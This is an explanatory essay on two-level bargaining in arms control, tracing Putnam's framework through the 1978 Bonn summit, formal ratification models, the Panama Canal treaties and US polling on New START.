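# Two-level bargaining in arms control: how politics at home shapes nuclear and AI agreements

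## What is a two-level game, and why must an arms agreement be accepted at home as well as abroad?

A two-level game is a negotiation in which a leader must satisfy foreign counterparts and domestic actors with the same agreement. A president who wants to cap nuclear warheads needs terms that the rival government will sign. Those terms must also be acceptable to senators, generals, party colleagues and voters, because some of them can block the deal and others can punish the president for making it. Limits on other weapons and dangerous technologies, including artificial intelligence, raise the same difficulty. The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) set out the framework and most of its vocabulary in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*. He based it on an economic case, the summit that the leaders of seven rich democracies held in Bonn in July 1978.

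### The Bonn summit

In the mid-1970s the rich economies were still recovering from the first oil shock. Jimmy Carter's incoming administration wanted Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies, which would help other countries grow. The Germans and the Japanese replied that careful managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts. They also complained about America's heavy oil imports, which were weakening the dollar and were high partly because price controls kept oil cheaper in the United States than on the world market. Carter's energy program was stuck in Congress.

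At Bonn the leaders exchanged pledges on economic growth and oil prices. "The World and Japan" Database's *Declaration, Bonn Summit* (1978) lists the pledges by country. The German delegation, under Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, would propose measures worth up to 1 percent of national product to the legislature by the end of August. Carter would raise American oil prices to the world level by the end of 1980. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda would aim for Japanese growth about 1.5 percentage points above the previous year's. The seven ended by promising to seek "parliamentary and public support" for these measures.

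According to Putnam, each of the three main governments contained a faction that already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding but could not get it through alone. In Germany, the trade unions, much of Chancellor Schmidt's party and officials in his office favored a stimulus, while the finance ministry, the junior coalition party and the bankers opposed it. In Japan, the trade ministry and business groups faced opposition from the Ministry of Finance. In the United States, Carter's economic officials wanted higher oil prices, which his political aides opposed. Foreign pressure enabled these factions to prevail. Schmidt feigned reluctance to the end, and only his close advisers knew he favored the stimulus.

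Declassified American records show the leaders openly managing one another's home audiences. In an April 1978 phone call, paraphrased in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Carter asked Schmidt to speak out on the importance of American energy action, because Americans followed Schmidt's words closely. That same month Carter wrote to Schmidt welcoming his willingness to stimulate the German economy if necessary, and agreed that nobody should discuss it in public yet. The State Department's *Minutes of the Bonn Economic Summit Meeting* show that Fukuda refused to let the declaration name a growth target of 7 percent, for fear of criticism in Japan. Carter suggested "1.5 percent" above the previous year instead. Fukuda objected that people would add this to last year's 5.4 percent, but then accepted it.

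Putnam's larger claim is that without the summit, the governments would very probably not have adopted these policies at the same scale and speed. That is harder to establish, as he concedes, and the case looks weaker for Germany than for the United States. A few days before the meeting, Vance, Blumenthal and colleagues, in *Memorandum to President Carter*, warned that the German package seemed to include measures Bonn would have taken anyway. They also passed on an embassy report that poor economic data had already improved the chances of a large stimulus. On oil, Congress had blocked decontrol under three presidents. Carter finally ordered it in April 1979, using authority the president already had, and Putnam reports that both supporters and opponents made the Bonn pledge central to the administration's internal debate. Carter's schedule ran to October 1981, nine months past the promised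 date and well after the 1980 election. Ronald Reagan lifted the remaining controls on January 28, 1981 (Reagan Library, 1981), so the United States kept its promise about four weeks late.

### Two tables, one agreement

Putnam pictures each leader at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with legislators, party figures, agency heads, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers. Level I is the bargaining between governments, which produces a tentative agreement. Level II is the bargaining inside each country over whether to accept it. Real negotiations are less orderly, since leaders sound out people at home before they go abroad, and the expectation of a refusal can end talks before anyone votes. The secret arms-for-hostages dealings between the American and Iranian governments in the 1980s collapsed as soon as they became public.

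Ratification, in Putnam's broad sense, is any domestic decision, formal or informal, that an agreement needs to take effect. A Senate vote is a formal example. Ratification can also fail without a parliamentary vote, as when a debtor government promises austerity to the International Monetary Fund but unions at home refuse to cooperate. The process does not have to be democratic. Japan's armed forces had a special say over the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which limited warships, because of how officials then interpreted the Japanese constitution.

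A country's win-set is the set of international agreements that its domestic actors would ratify in a yes-or-no decision. Both countries have to ratify the identical text, so a legislature that rewrites a clause has in effect rejected the deal, unless the other side agrees to the change. Domestic actors therefore compare a proposal with the no-agreement outcome, which is what would happen without a deal, rather than with better treaties that aren't on offer. The less they mind the no-agreement outcome, the smaller the win-set.

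Any deal has to lie inside both countries' win-sets, so the two must overlap. Putnam draws this as a line with one country's ideal at each end. Suppose 0 is the best outcome for country X and 100 the best for country Y. X's legislature will ratify anything up to 60, and Y's will ratify anything from 40 upward, so a deal must fall between 40 and 60. If Y starts to require a larger majority and its minimum rises to 50, a deal is still possible, and Y has lost only the outcomes it liked least. If the minimum rises to 70, the overlap disappears and the talks fail. A small win-set can thus be an advantage in bargaining, as the economist Thomas Schelling had argued in 1960, as well as a danger. Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements over the Falkland Islands before they went to war in 1982, but one government or the other rejected each of them for domestic reasons.

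A government may break a promise by choice, because it gains from cheating, or because ratification fails at home. The first is called voluntary defection and the second involuntary defection. One of Putnam's examples of involuntary defection is Prime Minister Eisaku Sato, who could not keep a promise he made to President Richard Nixon in a dispute over Japanese textiles.

At Bonn, the worry was involuntary defection. The package had no staged exchange to protect anyone from cheating, and Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter decided on oil. The Americans worked hard to persuade the others that Carter could deliver exactly what was on offer and no more. Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn before the summit, and later spoke to Schmidt at length about the politics of oil, to explain that immediate decontrol was impossible but decontrol by 1981 was feasible.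 Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a leader chose to cheat or failed to win approval at home, and a leader who chose to cheat has every reason to blame the legislature.

The chief negotiator is the leader who sits at both tables. In the simplest version of the framework, the negotiator has no opinions and only looks for a deal that constituents will accept. Actual leaders have convictions, careers and existing supporters to protect, and they can veto a deal even if both countries would ratify it. Putnam interprets the American rejection of the Versailles Treaty this way. On the best evidence he could find, perhaps 80 percent of the public and of the Senate would have accepted the treaty in 1919 with certain reservations, and Britain and France would have tolerated them. President Woodrow Wilson would not, and he told the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing."

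### Arms treaties and the US Senate

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, test or deploy, often by setting ceilings and letting each side check the other's compliance. New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). Before the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, Russia offered to observe the ceilings for one more year, without verification. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied before then, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

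No successor treaty is under negotiation. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, which the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls useful but "woefully insufficient." If they reach no agreement, there will be no binding ceilings, and the three countries do not fear that outcome equally. China has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that this gives Beijing less motive to accept limits.

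In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present and voting. If all 100 vote, 67 must vote yes, so 34 can block it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the president submits the treaty, the Foreign Relations Committee examines it and may decline to act, and the full Senate votes on a resolution of ratification. The president ratifies the treaty after the Senate consents, but Arthur Rynearson notes in an interview on the Senate's website that a president who has won the vote may still decide against it. Presidents also make executive agreements, which do not go through this vote.

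Senators can attach reservations and other conditions to a treaty by simple majority, before the two-thirds vote. Fifty-one senators can therefore add a condition that the other government may refuse. This fits badly with Putnam's scheme, in which ratification is a yes or no to the text the negotiators brought home. Putnam mentions the exception in a footnote, but it deserves more attention for arms treaties.

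### What makes a win-set larger or smaller

Putnam argues that the size of a win-set depends on domestic preferences and coalitions, domestic institutions, and the negotiators' strategies. Among the institutional factors, a two-thirds rule almost always leaves a smaller win-set than a simple majority would. Strong party discipline enlarges the win-set because a leader can count on backing for a wider range of deals. Insulation from domestic pressure also enlarges it, although a dictator is less convincing when claiming that public opinion rules out a concession.

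People's preferences depend first on what they would lose without a deal. Citizens of small, trade-dependent countries lose more when cooperation breaks down, so Putnam expects them to support agreements more readily than Americans do. Publicity also matters because it tends to draw in people who worry less about failure. Their involvement shrinks the effective win-set, which helps explain why diplomats like secrecy. Putnam thinks publicity had this effect on both sides in the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s.

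On some issues, everyone at home wants to move in the same direction, and people disagree only about how hard to push. Putnam calls these issues homogeneous and includes among them the SALT talks, the American–Soviet negotiations on strategic arms. Such issues divide politicians into hawks, who put more weight on military advantage over a rival relative to its cost, and doves, who put less. No American senator was likely to complain that a treaty cut Soviet missiles too deeply, but senators disagreed about how much to risk a deadlock for deeper cuts. On a homogeneous issue, each extra concession from the other side improves a negotiator's odds of ratification. The negotiator finds few allies in the rival's capital, however, and is hurt by division at home, because strong hawks make involuntary defection more likely.

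On heterogeneous issues, domestic interests conflict in several directions. Some Americans rejected the Versailles Treaty as too harsh on Germany and others as too lenient, so greater toughness could not have satisfied them all. On such issues, a negotiator may find silent allies among domestic groups in the other country, as Carter did among the German unions. Arms control can also be heterogeneous. Putnam mentions an agreement that trades seaborne weapons against airborne ones, where different groups at home could want opposite bargains.

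He then gives a voting example to show that division can help. There are two possible agreements, A and B, and the alternative to either is no agreement. In the divided country, 45 percent of constituents like A best, then no agreement, then B. Another 45 percent like B best, then no agreement, then A. The remaining 10 percent prefer B to A but would take either over no agreement. In the united country, 90 percent like A best, then no agreement, then B, and the other 10 percent have the same preferences as the last group in the divided country.

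| | Support for A against no agreement | Support for B against no agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Divided country | 45 + 10 = 55% | 45 + 10 = 55% |
| United country | 90 + 10 = 100% | 10% |

By simple majority, the divided country would ratify either A or B, while the united country would ratify only A. If the foreign government can accept only B, only the divided country can make a deal. The divided country can ratify either agreement because a tenth of its people would accept either one. If it were instead split into two camps of 50 percent, each preferring no agreement to the other's, neither A nor B would get a majority.

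The result also depends on the voting rule. Putnam's figures assume a simple majority, but American treaties need two-thirds of the Senate, so 55 percent is not enough. Under that rule, the divided country ratifies neither agreement, while the united one still ratifies A. The example is therefore a good argument that division sometimes helps, but not that it helps a president who needs two-thirds of the Senate.

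### Changing the vote at home

Negotiators can influence domestic support for an agreement. The most familiar tool is the side payment, a benefit given to a domestic actor in return for that support. The Carter White House offered wavering senators public works projects and other inducements to win their votes for the Panama Canal Treaty. Putnam advises judging a side payment by the votes it changes. A modest concession that wins over an undecided senator is worth more than a generous one to a senator who would have voted yes anyway. The same holds for concessions one government offers to help a deal through the other's legislature. Putnam also thought high standing at home helps a leader win ratification.

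Linking issues internationally can win domestic votes that side payments from the domestic budget cannot. Suppose most members of Congress oppose higher oil prices, but some would change their vote in return for more jobs in export industries. Congress cannot make the German economy grow, but a president who returns from a summit with a German promise to expand its economy can offer those jobs. Opponents of higher oil prices may then lose their majority, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage and considers it crucial to the Bonn deal.

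Foreign pressure can also change what people at home want, an effect that Putnam calls reverberation. People may heed outsiders' views when nobody is sure which policy is right, and because offending partners can do harm in the long run. One reluctant German came to support the stimulus after even the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious organization of central bankers, had endorsed the general idea. But pressure can also provoke a backlash, which Putnam expects to be more likely when the public sees the source of the pressure as an adversary. He also thinks that persuasion from abroad is rarer in military negotiations than in economic ones. Both points suggest that foreign pressure is less likely to help in talks between nuclear rivals than it was at Bonn.

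Even among allies, the effect of an international pledge on politics at home was uncertain. Vance and colleagues told Carter that the stronger the energy pledge at the Bonn summit, the more likely Congress was to pass Senator Robert Dole's amendment, which would have ended the president's power to impose fees on imported oil. They also wondered whether a clear success at the summit might change that.

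A negotiator has reasons both to enlarge and to shrink the win-set, the range of agreements that would be accepted at home. A larger win-set makes agreement easier but invites the other side to ask for more. Rousing the public, for instance by talking about a "missile gap," shows resolve abroad, but a public that believes the warning may later reject a compromise. Preparing the public for concessions makes a compromise easier to accept at home, but it can signal weaker resolve to the other government.

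Putnam called the two-level game a metaphor and hoped that others would turn it into formal models. He expected this to be difficult, in large part because of linkage and reverberation. If a foreign deal creates new options at home, and foreign pressure changes minds there, a modeler cannot solve the domestic game first and feed the answer into the international one. Poor information is another difficulty, since the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in one another's countries. The framework also implies that a smaller win-set brings better terms but a greater risk of no deal, and Putnam had no way to calculate which effect would be larger in a given negotiation.

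## Does a negotiator with tied hands get a better deal?

Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator can gain from being unable to give way. He began with unions and employers, as Humphreys notes in *Strategic Ratification*, and extended the point to governments. Suppose a law limits what American officials may concede, and everyone can see that Congress won't meet in time to change it. The other government must then choose between terms the law allows and no deal, so it gains nothing by pressing the officials harder. Political scientists use the term "Schelling conjecture" for the claim that a negotiator visibly constrained at home gets a better deal abroad. Schelling also warned that such a position may require more than the other side can concede, in which case the talks break down.

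Putnam restated the argument in terms of win-sets: the larger a negotiator's win-set looks, the more the other side can push for. Oddly, this implies that political weakness at home should help a negotiator. Putnam tentatively suggested that Argentina's shaky president Raúl Alfonsín should be able to get better terms from foreign creditors than Mexico's more secure Miguel de la Madrid. A country might also bargain best by sending a clerk, who has no favors to hand out at home and so cannot widen the win-set. Foreign governments anticipate this, so they refuse to deal with junior officials and may demand that a negotiator secure some room to compromise at home before the talks begin.

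### The conjecture in numbers

Suppose countries X and Y are bargaining over how to divide 100 points. X's legislature will ratify any deal that gives X at least 30, and Y's will ratify any deal that gives X at most 70. Assume the negotiators know both limits and always settle halfway between them.

| Highest X share that Y will ratify | Deals both would ratify | X gets | Y gets |
|---|---|---|---|
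| 70 | 30 to 70 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 30 to 50 | 40 | 60 |
| 25 | none | no deal | no deal |

When Y's limit falls from 70 to 50, Y gains 10 points without its negotiator bargaining any better. If the limit falls to 25, it is too strict for any deal to be possible. If both legislatures become stricter by the same amount, say to 45 for X and 55 for Y, the deal stays at 50 but the range of possible deals shrinks from 40 points to 10.

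This result depends largely on the halfway rule. If Y can instead make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer X exactly 30 whether its own limit is 70 or 50, so the stricter legislature gains Y nothing. If X makes the only offer, it will ask for 70 or 50, whichever is Y's limit, so the stricter legislature gains Y 20 points instead of 10. If both sides regard an even split as the natural outcome, they may settle at 50 in both cases. Putnam thought such obvious solutions were also easier to sell at home. A constraint therefore helps most when the other side would otherwise have taken most of the gains.

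### Who can refuse, and what happens next

Since 1988, political scientists have replaced the halfway rule with formal games whose outcomes depend on who makes offers, who can reject them and what each player knows. One of their first questions was why ratification ever fails. Putnam observes in a footnote that negotiators who knew exactly what would pass at home would never bring back a deal that would be rejected. Involuntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because ratification fails, therefore happens only if someone misjudged the vote.

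Keisuke Iida's 1996 model addresses that problem. As Humphreys describes it, two governments divide a fixed sum, and each legislator has a minimum that the country must receive to win their vote. The middle legislator's minimum is then the one that matters. Iida's legislators usually accept any offer above their minimum, but in one example a single legislator rejects an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one.

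Uncertainty about the vote can also leave the constrained side with a worse deal. According to Putnam, a government that doubts whether its counterpart can deliver will ask for more generous terms to offset the risk, and it may pretend to doubt in order to get them. A negotiator therefore wants the other side to believe that the deal on the table will certainly pass and that a slightly worse one will certainly fail. Senator Byrd's 1978 trip to Bonn was meant to create that belief. Putnam also mentions a riskier method, which is to submit a trial agreement at home and let it lose.

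In Jongryn Mo's 1994 model, four players divide a fixed sum, and domestic actors can do more than vote, because a player who rejects a proposal may get to make the next one. Tough domestic players who would demand a lot from the foreign government make delay less attractive to it, so it concedes more now. But when one domestic player has a veto, making that player tougher can leave the home negotiator worse off. Humphreys traces both effects to the chance that domestic rivals will take over the negotiation. When he sets that chance to zero in Mo's model, the ratification requirement makes no difference.

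A threat to the leader's job can work the same way. In Hayes and Smith's (1997) model, which Humphreys also reviews, voters have no say over the agreement itself but can replace the leader with someone who can alter it. A leader facing a more hawkish challenger can urge the other government to settle now rather than deal with somebody worse later. But the challenger may also win. A strong rival can harm the leader even when the rivalry has no effect on the bargaining, so a better deal for the country need not be good for the leader who negotiates it.

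### When nobody can check the excuse

Most early models constrained only one of the two negotiators. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, constrained both. If both constraints are public knowledge, a version of the conjecture still holds. A negotiator with a high constraint gets a better deal against a negotiator with a low or medium constraint than if neither were constrained, and the other negotiator gets a worse deal.

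Tarar also finds that when the constraints are private information, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither side wants to abandon) in which agreement comes late and both countries end up worse off than if neither negotiator had been constrained. Private information can therefore remove the advantage of a high constraint, though it does not always do so.

A simpler game than Tarar's shows how the advantage disappears. Suppose X can make one final offer and values no deal as much as a share of 30. Y's leader would personally let X have up to 70. Y's legislature is either lenient, with a limit of 70, or strict, with a limit of 50, and X doesn't know which. If X knew, it would ask for 70 when the legislature was lenient and 50 when it was strict, so Y's leader would get 20 points more with a strict one. But Y's leader will claim either way that the legislature is strict, so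 X learns nothing from the claim.

X has to gamble on whether Y's legislature is lenient or strict. If X asks for 50, it gets 50 for certain. If X asks for 70, it gets 70 if the legislature is lenient and no deal, worth 30, if it is strict. If X thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the legislature is lenient, the higher demand is worth 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 on average, so X asks for 70. If the legislature is in fact strict, it refuses. Y's leader told the truth about it but gets no deal, and is worse off than a leader with a lenient legislature if the failure wastes time or damages goodwill. If X puts the chance at 40 percent, the higher demand is worth only 46, so X asks for 50. Y's leader then gets the better deal even if the legislature is lenient and would have accepted the demand for 70.

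Every negotiator has a reason to claim that politics at home limits what they can concede. Putnam quotes a British diplomat who called this "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation." Constraints that outsiders can verify, such as a voting rule in a constitution, should therefore give a negotiator more leverage than a leader's private account of what colleagues will tolerate.

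### Whose gain is it?

A better deal for the country may not be better for the negotiator. *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining* (Tarar 2005) compares leaders who answer to different voters. A nationally elected president benefits from a ratification constraint. But when the legislators who must approve the deal have different supporters from the leader's, the leader does worse as the legislators demand more. Tarar's example is a prime minister who runs a minority or coalition government of parties with opposing constituencies.

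Suppose a coalition partner's threat to vote no raises the country's share from 50 to 60, but the share the partner demands for voting yes rises from 10 to 30. The prime minister's own voters are left with 30 instead of 40. A president who cares equally about everyone in the country would see a gain of 10. By this logic, an American president who cares mainly about his own party's voters may gain less from a difficult Senate than we would expect of someone elected by the whole country.

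Humphreys thinks a different feature of the model produces the harm. Tarar's legislators have a fallback if they refuse the deal, so failure does not hurt them much. Humphreys finds that without that fallback, the constraint makes no difference in the parliamentary case. On his reading, the result applies where legislators would lose little from a breakdown, and we can learn little from it about cases where a breakdown would hurt everyone.

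### Legislators who hold out for more

Humphreys's own model covers those more harmful breakdowns. Two negotiators take turns making offers, and any deal they reach needs the approval of a third player, the ratifier. All three know what the others want, prefer any deal to none, and would rather have a deal sooner. On Putnam's account, such a ratifier should have no power because it would approve anything. Humphreys lets the ratifier reject a deal and wait for a better one, because in practice a no vote often reopens the talks.

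Suppose X and Y are dividing a dollar, Y makes the first offer, and each values a dollar agreed in the next round at 90 cents today. With no legislature involved, Y offers X about 47 cents, just enough to stop X from waiting. Now suppose X has a legislature that receives a small slice of whatever X gets and values a dollar agreed in the next round at 95 cents today. Under Humphreys's formula, Y then offers about 66 cents. X's leader would have accepted less, but the more patient legislature would not, so Y is in effect bargaining with the legislature. If the legislature received no slice, it would gain nothing by holding out and the offer would stay at 47 cents.

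Senators serve six years and a president four, so senators may well be more patient than the president in a treaty fight. Putnam suggests that Senator Henry Cabot Lodge may have been holding out in 1919, since a well-informed senator could vote against a treaty that the other side found comfortable in the hope of getting a second version that was better for the United States. But Wilson would not accept Lodge's reservations, and the treaty failed. Holding out works in Humphreys's model partly because the model always allows another round of bargaining.

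In the model, disagreement at home can also help or hurt a negotiator, depending on the issue. Negotiators usually bargain over several issues, disagreeing on some and wanting much the same thing on others. Humphreys finds that a negotiator gains from a ratifier who is more extreme on the disputed issues and loses from one who disagrees on the issues where the negotiators agree.

If two governments negotiating an arms treaty disagree over the number of missiles but both prefer light inspections, senators who want deeper cuts in the rival's missiles strengthen their president's bargaining position. Senators who mainly want intrusive inspections weaken it, because the rival can keep its missiles and win their votes by accepting more inspections than the president wanted. Divided government, in which the president's opponents control the legislature, can therefore help or hurt the president's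 position, depending on what the opponents want and how strongly they want it.

In rare cases a ratifier harms both sides. Humphreys constructs one with two very impatient negotiators, each of whom would rather accept the other's favorite deal at once than wait for a better one. The ratifier is patient and would rather wait for the first negotiator's favorite deal than accept the second negotiator's favorite at once. To satisfy the ratifier, the second negotiator has to change the offer on a point that the first cares about. The second negotiator's payoff falls from 10 to 9.7, and the first's from 9 to 8.3. Humphreys gets this result only with both extreme impatience and a prize that is hard to divide. Otherwise, he finds that the conjecture holds very widely when failure would leave everyone worse off.

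Voting rules at home also affect the deal. Sethi and Yoo's *Group bargaining* models two groups that divide a fixed surplus, each of which must approve the deal by its own required majority. In the model, a group's total share rises with the majority it requires and does not depend on its size. A higher threshold also spreads the gains more evenly within the group. An example from the University of Utah is a treaty between the United States and Mexico. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee came from Texas, which might have let Mexico offer terms that favored Texas at California's expense. But the treaty needed 64 votes in what was then a 96-member Senate, which limited how far Mexico could play the states against each other.

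### Leaders who tie their own hands

A leader without a strict legislature can try to create a constraint by making a public promise. The promise constrains the leader if breaking it carries an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public commitment. A prime minister who tells voters that she will accept no fewer than 55 points gains a new reason to refuse 50.

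The other leader can do the same, and then the two promises conflict. In the earlier example, two countries would otherwise split 100 points evenly, and no deal is worth 30 to each. Each leader can publicly pledge to bring home at least 55 points, but loses 5 points for breaking the pledge. We assume that a leader who pledges alone gets 55. If both pledge, one gets 55 and the other has to break the pledge, getting 45 minus the 5-point penalty, or 40. If each is equally likely to give way, each can expect an average of 47.5.

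| Payoffs to X and Y | Y makes no pledge | Y pledges to get 55 |
|---|---|---|
| X makes no pledge | 50 and 50 | 45 and 55 |
| X pledges to get 55 | 55 and 45 | 47.5 and 47.5 on average |

If Y stays quiet, X gets 55 by making the pledge and 50 by not making it. If Y makes the pledge, X gets 47.5 by doing the same and 45 by staying quiet. X is therefore better off making the pledge in either case, and so is Y. But when both make it, each gets 47.5 instead of the 50 they would have had if both had stayed quiet. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Secret talks offer a way out because the leaders make no public promises that they would later have to take back.

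A higher penalty for breaking a pledge makes the pledge more convincing, but it also makes it more dangerous for both leaders to make conflicting pledges. If the penalty is more than 15 points, a leader who broke a pledge by accepting 45 points would end up with less than the 30 they would get with no deal. Neither leader would then give way, and the talks would fail even though an even split would have suited both.

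Leaders may be less keen to tie their hands than the theory implies. Reiter (2025), in *Untied Hands*, argues that states making military threats prefer to keep the freedom to back down, because the alternative may be a catastrophic war. A note on the book from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that alliance treaties typically leave their members similar flexibility. Reiter's evidence concerns threats of war, where being bound is far more dangerous than in treaty talks. A leader who cannot accept a compromise on missile numbers loses a treaty, a risk that may be worth taking for better terms.

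Still, American trade negotiators have also sought more freedom. In the 1960s they promised to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to go along. A reputation for failing to deliver had become a bigger problem for them than a lack of bargaining power. As Putnam recounts, Congress then guaranteed in a 1974 trade law that future agreements would get a yes-or-no vote, in part to reassure foreign governments.

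### Sixty-seven senators and the Panama Canal

In 1977, the United States and Panama were negotiating the return of the canal and the surrounding zone, which the United States had controlled under a 1903 treaty. The Carter administration needed the votes of 67 senators for any new treaty, and it made sure Panama knew. Putnam, drawing on a study of the talks, reports that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance mentioned the number several times, and that Carter warned Panama's ruler, General Omar Torrijos, in a personal letter that further American concessions would endanger ratification. Vance had cited Congress from the start. According to a State Department record, when Panama's foreign minister asked early in 1977 for a joint statement promising to finish that year, Vance replied that naming a date would cause problems in Congress.

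Money became the main dispute. By late July, according to *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, Panama had cut the annual payment it demanded from $300 million to $150 million and the lump sum from $1 billion to $460 million. The Americans were discussing 30 cents per ton of shipping, plus more than $400 million in loans and guarantees but no grants. Vance advised Carter to tell the Panamanians that he sympathized but had to work within "very powerful restraints" at home, and that the coming offer would be the most the United States could do.

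Soon afterward, Bunker and Linowitz, the two American negotiators, reported to Carter that Panama had "abandoned their excessive demands." In *Memorandum From Ambassador at Large (Bunker) and Panama Canal Treaty Co-Negotiator (Linowitz)*, they thought it entirely possible that the two countries would agree on a treaty the following week. They recommended two changes to the American offer. The 30 cents a ton would rise with inflation, and Panama would receive a fixed $10 million a year, plus up to $10 million more when canal revenues allowed. Carter approved both changes.

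This looks like an example of the Schelling conjecture, and the Senate certainly influenced what American officials were willing to sign. In *Status of Canal Negotiations*, Jordan and Hyland (1977) warned Carter on August 6 that a clause on building a new sea-level canal might cause trouble in the Senate, because it would let Panama exclude the United States and bring in another country such as the Soviet Union. Torrijos had drafted the clause the night before with five other Latin American and Caribbean leaders.

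But Panama had other reasons to give way. According to minutes published by the National Security Archive, an American negotiator told a White House policy meeting in early 1977 that the Panamanians were more flexible than ever before. "They need a treaty," he explained, because their economy was in bad shape. In July, Brzezinski told Carter in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* that, according to an intelligence report, Torrijos was ready to conclude an agreement, despite his ambassador's warnings of a breakdown. Panama may also never have expected to get the $300 million a year it first demanded. Given how badly it needed a treaty, it would probably have come down a long way even if the Senate had required only a simple majority.

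The Americans also improved their "last" offer within weeks, once Panama was close to accepting. Politics at home did limit what they could offer, but they did not know exactly how much, and they had a reason to overstate the limit.

The Senate's influence grew after Carter and Torrijos signed the treaties on September 7. In October, Carter wrote in his diary, quoted in an editorial note to another memorandum by Vance, that he saw no chance of ratification without a clearer statement of American rights to defend the canal after 2000 and to move ships through quickly in an emergency. Carter and Torrijos issued a joint statement on these rights. During the Senate debate in 1978, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Senate And The Canal* put the count at roughly 57 senators for the treaties or leaning that way, 23 against and 20 undecided. Several undecided senators asked for changes. As Vance told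 Carter, the administration used a private channel to test proposed wording on Torrijos's officials before senators offered it.

Torrijos was also constrained by then. Panamanians had approved the treaties in a plebiscite, and he used their vote much as Carter used the Senate. The State Department's *Transcript of a Telephone Conversation Between President Carter and General Torrijos* records a call on the eve of the first Senate vote, in which Carter asked him to stay silent about reservations that senators were about to attach. Torrijos said Panama had "gone to the limit of the concessions we can make" and wanted the treaty his people had approved, but he agreed to say nothing until after the vote. On March 16, 1978, the Senate approved the neutrality treaty, which covers the canal's status after 2000, by 68 votes to 32, one vote more than the two-thirds it needed.

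The Senate gave Carter an argument against further concessions in 1977 and forced him to seek more from Panama in 1978. The second effect nearly caused the agreement to fail. It is also easier to demonstrate, because the officials' own records show that they went back to Torrijos for statements and wording that were not in the signed treaties.

Researchers have used the conjecture to explain other results. In a co-written article on trade talks between the European Union and the United States, Meunier credits the EU's frequent successes to the bargaining power that its unusual institutions give its negotiators. Koenig and Slapin (2004) use the same idea to explain why some governments get more than others at EU treaty conferences, where every member has a veto. Both uses are plausible, but bargaining success has other causes, such as the EU's huge market, which American exporters want to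 enter. A convincing test would compare negotiations that differ only in how hard ratification is, and the Panama case offers no such comparison.

### When tied hands help

An American president negotiating a nuclear treaty meets some of the requirements unusually well. The two-thirds rule is in the Constitution, so a rival can verify it, and newspapers count the votes. The hawks he has to satisfy mostly want more from the rival on the points in dispute, and that kind of dissent helps in Humphreys's model. He also answers to a national electorate.

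Much then depends on the rival, which must want an agreement enough to make the concessions the Senate would require, and must have enough political support at home to make them. A government that is content without a treaty can end the talks when it learns how strict the Senate is. One whose generals or party leaders are just as strict can cite the same constraint in return. The rival must also believe that the Senate would approve the deal on offer, since it has little reason to make a painful concession for a treaty that 34 senators will reject anyway.

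## Does public opinion constrain nuclear negotiators?

A president who wants better terms from Moscow or Beijing can cite voters as a constraint, as well as the Senate. Foreign governments can look up the Senate's two-thirds rule, but they, and often the president, can only guess what American voters would tolerate. Political scientists disagree about whether public opinion limits the nuclear agreements governments sign. It could do so in at least four ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

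| How the public could matter | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Voters reward or punish the leader at the next election | Enough voters know about the agreement, care about it and change their votes because of it |
| Organized movements push a government toward talks or away from them | Officials' records or testimony show that protests changed their position |
| Constituents press the legislators who must approve the deal | Legislators who hear from constituents vote against their party or their own earlier views |
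| Leaders avoid whatever they expect the public to blame them for later | Officials choose differently when they expect a different public reaction |

Fear of later blame is the hardest form of public influence to detect. A leader who drops an unpopular concession before anyone hears of it faces no protests or lost votes, so a quiet public may have no influence or may already have got what it wanted. A poll in which most people agree with a policy is not enough to show that the public influenced it, because the leader may have persuaded them.

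### Broad support, little attention

In early December 2010, the month the Senate approved New START, 16 percent of Americans had heard a lot about the treaty, 52 percent a little and 31 percent nothing, according to Pew Research Center's *Public's Views on Lame-Duck Issues* (2010). The Russian public was no better informed. A month after the two presidents signed the treaty, 52 percent of Russians had never heard of it and only 8 percent knew that it aimed to cut both arsenals, according to The Moscow Times' *Half of Russians Unaware of New START*.

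Among people who had heard at least a little about the treaty, Pew found 54 percent in favor of ratification and 24 percent against. This group made up 68 percent of the sample, so the supporters in it came to about 37 percent of all adults. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) cites the poll as showing that a majority of Americans supported the treaty, but Pew's figures don't establish that.

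Other polls did find majorities, but the size of the majority depended on the question. Gallup (2013) gives the result of its own December 2010 poll, and Gallup's *Majority Supports Ratification START Treaty* reports the results of CNN and CBS polls from around the same time.

| Pollster | What it asked about | In favor |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Voting for or against the treaty, as in a referendum | 51% |
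| Pew | Senate ratification (people who had heard of the treaty) | 54% |
| CNN | Senate ratification, after a reminder that the treaty would reduce both arsenals | 73% |
| CBS | The general idea of a US–Russian agreement to limit nuclear weapons | 82% |

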